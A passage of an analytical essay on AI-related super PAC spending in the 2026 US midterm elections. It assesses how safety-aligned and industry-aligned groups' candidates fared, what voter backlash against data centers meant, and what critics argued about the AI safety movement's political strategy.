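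By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to calculations from campaign filings in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). This imbalance made the Republican half of Public First's strategy harder. Public First could truthfully tell a Republican that it supported both parties, but the Republican could see that most of the attacks from people who wanted AI rules were aimed at Republicans.

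### The results

According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million on candidates by November 6. Groups that favored stronger rules, including Tomorrow Together, Guardrails Alliance, and Public First and its allies, accounted for $44.4 million of this, and the industry side for $27.9 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the total at $79 million, most of it spent before November.

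Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), and AI money was about 2 percent of that on either count. Little of the AI money went to races that could change who controlled Congress. Less than a week before the vote, Sledge found that the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

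Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), flipping more than 40 House seats. The table gives the results Gage lists for the two main networks, except Leading the Future's many safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
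| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted 12 of these 13 results, and knowing which network had backed each candidate would have added almost nothing. In a Florida race, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by the safety network.

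So neither the losses of Public First's Republicans nor the wins of its Democrats are evidence of how conservatives or other voters received its message. Suppose its advertising gained each Republican two points in a year when the party as a whole lost six. The advertising would have worked, and the candidates would still have lost close races. Measuring the effect would require comparing these Republicans with similar ones who got no help, and four losses and one win are too few for that.

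The race of Ricketts, a Republican incumbent in Nebraska, doesn't show that the strategy worked either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. Crypto donors valued Ricketts's seat on the Senate Banking Committee. If money saved him, most of it probably came from those donors.

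The same caution applies to the groups that attacked candidates. Every candidate whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed in November lost, but that record of 11 for 11 counts Husted twice, and nine of the ten people on it were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. Crypto groups had spent $64 million to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, and Brown won anyway, so Tomorrow Together's share of $2.5 million probably didn't decide the race. A Democratic wave could explain every defeat except Gomez's.

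Public First still claimed success, calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." He had grounds for this, since Leading the Future had lost all three of the competitive races it picked. Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### What voters objected to

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. That is surprisingly high for a subject that Leicht had described as a low priority for voters in early 2025. But the figure combines two issues, and a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared superintelligence.

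Other evidence suggests that most of the anger was about data centers. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centers. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, about three times what all the super PACs favoring stronger AI rules spent on candidates. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and took a Senate seat from the Republicans. Graham had been the industry's biggest bet in a competitive race.

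Transformer, which tracked the spending, judged that this was not "the AI election". That is fair if it means that candidates' views on frontier models decided few votes. Building AI was clearly an issue in 2026, but as a question of local costs and political favors. "This election was about costs and corruption," the Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) also gives the best reason to think that AI safety has not yet become partisan. Its scorecard rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), based on votes and public statements. The two parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, national security and the economy, but far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

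The averages are encouraging but easy to read too much into. Congress has held few votes on frontier models, so the safety scores probably depend heavily on statements, which carry less political risk than votes. Two parties can also have similar averages because both are divided. Of the 15 House Republicans whom Newsweek listed as defeated, 13 had booster scores, but this doesn't show that those scores hurt them. We would need to know how many of the Republicans who won also had booster scores.

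The election still creates a risk for the safety groups because they were allied with opponents of data centers, the AI issue that divided the parties most in 2026. If Republicans come to see every AI rule as part of the campaign against data centers, the agreement on safety may not last. Leicht had warned about this in 2025, though the groups could hardly have kept data centers out of the election by ignoring them.

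### Leicht's case against a single bet

Leicht returned to the subject in *The Flood*, after the New York primary. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies went public, and many of them to spend money on AI safety. He worried that nearly all of that money would go through a handful of organizations with one set of tactics and alliances, and wrote that the movement was "overcommitted to this one bet".

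His main example was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill presented by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded CAISI. In return, the industry would have got preemption of many state laws on AI development. This was close to the bargain Leicht had long recommended.

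Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson's other organization, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the ads left out what the bill would do for safety and attacked preemption by linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

In 2025 the groups had used child protection to defend the states' power to pass laws on frontier models, but now one of them was using it to oppose a federal law on those models. Leicht thought the coalition explained this. Child safety groups and labor unions had little to gain from a bill that gave up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier developers, so a safety group that wanted to keep those allies couldn't easily accept such a bill. If he is right, the reframing had begun to limit what the groups could ask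 for.

The groups had reasonable grounds for waiting. They believed that concern about AI was growing and that state laws were getting stronger, so the next offer would be better. They also had little reason to trust the administration to enforce the new federal rules. The Democratic victory in November makes waiting look wiser than it did when Leicht wrote. He also admitted that he liked the draft and that it was unlikely to pass anyway.

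But Leicht was mainly worried about the next politician with an unusual proposal. A member of Congress who cared about extinction but disagreed with the coalition about copyright or privacy might look at what happened to Trahan and keep quiet. He also thought a few visible networks invited opposition. His example was New York, where Leading the Future spent only about half as much as Public First and got the result it wanted. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because by his own account Lasher had been the favorite from the start and might have won without any of the spending.

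Leicht proposed many separate organizations with different messages and donors. Some would appeal to defense hawks or free-market conservatives, others would call for a pause, and they would sometimes oppose each other. This would make it harder to dismiss AI safety as the cause of one faction. It could also leave Congress with a dozen incompatible requests, though Leicht replied that the movement already lacked a stable demand.

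### The new Congress

The members of Congress who take office in January 2027 include some whom the safety groups had little hope of seeing elected two years earlier. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Abdul El-Sayed, who called for a ban on superintelligence during his campaign, beat the Republican Mike Rogers for a Senate seat in Michigan. Both men can now introduce bills, but their wins don't prove that swing voters want AI safety laws, since Wiener's city is overwhelmingly Democratic and El-Sayed ran in a strong year for Democrats.

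Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, so a law on frontier models will need Republican support. Public First tried to build that support but mostly failed to add to it in November. The populists' plan to make AI regulation a Democratic cause could help win elections, but it would make Republican votes harder to get.

Defeat may persuade Republicans where advertising did not. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should write the White House accord into law before 2028. This would give legal force to a pledge that included outside audits. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and was already talking about 2028. It would probably accept such a law only if the law also overrode state AI laws.
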